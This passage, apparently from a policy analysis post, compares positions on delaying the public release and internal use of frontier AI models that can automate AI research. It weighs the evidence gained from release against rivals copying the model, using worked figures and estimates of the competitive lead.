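| *Beware delaying public deployment* | Early, unless development and internal use also wait | Only after public release, once a model can nearly or fully automate AI research |
| Wide gap for defenders | Late enough never to advance the public frontier | Can continue |
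| National lead | Restricted where rivals would copy | Can continue, slowing only as far as the lead allows |
| Internal-only models | None, apart from narrower products | Can continue |
| No further training | None for models that nobody can control | Stops |
| Bostrom | After a brief pause | Fast until the pause |

The positions differ most over the risks of withholding a model, which depend on how the company uses it. If the company locks the model away, withholding does little harm, because a hidden flaw harms nobody and the evidence from release would protect few people until the company wants to use the model. If the company uses the model to write its successor's training code, a hidden flaw can do damage every day and may pass to the successor.

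Doubling the harm avoided in the worked example, to allow for the successor, raises the evidence value from 9 to 18 units if limited access finds no flaws, or from 1.8 to 3.6 if it finds 80% of them. With strong defences, the 80% case was nearly even and now favours release by 1.6 units. With no defences, release is still the worse choice, though by only 2 units if limited access finds nothing.

The leading companies do use withheld models to build their successors. METR judged that AI's research work was probably the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress. Anthropic's November measures only partly meet the demand for a matching delay, because the release pause has no stated end date while the limits on training and internal use are short. If the release pause outlasts the training delay, the gap between internal and public models will grow.

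Public release is not necessarily the best remedy, because embedded evaluators, unlike customers, can watch a model work on its successor. The AI Futures premise is a stronger argument for gathering evidence about internal use than for gathering it through customers.

The post proposes that companies release a model capable of automating AI research before using it for that research themselves. Before the model was used to build its successor, outsiders could find the flaws that show up quickly, and a two-week wait like Anthropic's would be long enough to find many of them. But rivals could start copying the model on the day of its release, and could also use it for their own research while its developer waited. The first company to adopt the rule would lose some of its lead, so a company is unlikely to adopt it alone.

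Delaying release and internal use together avoids that problem, because rivals get nothing to copy or use in the meantime, but it slows progress at home. ChinaTalk estimates that restricting American companies' computing power or research methods would shorten their lead but not end it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power. By IFP's figures, giving up half of that power would set them back a little over three months. Rivals would still make progress on their own, and they could try to steal the weights of the unused model.
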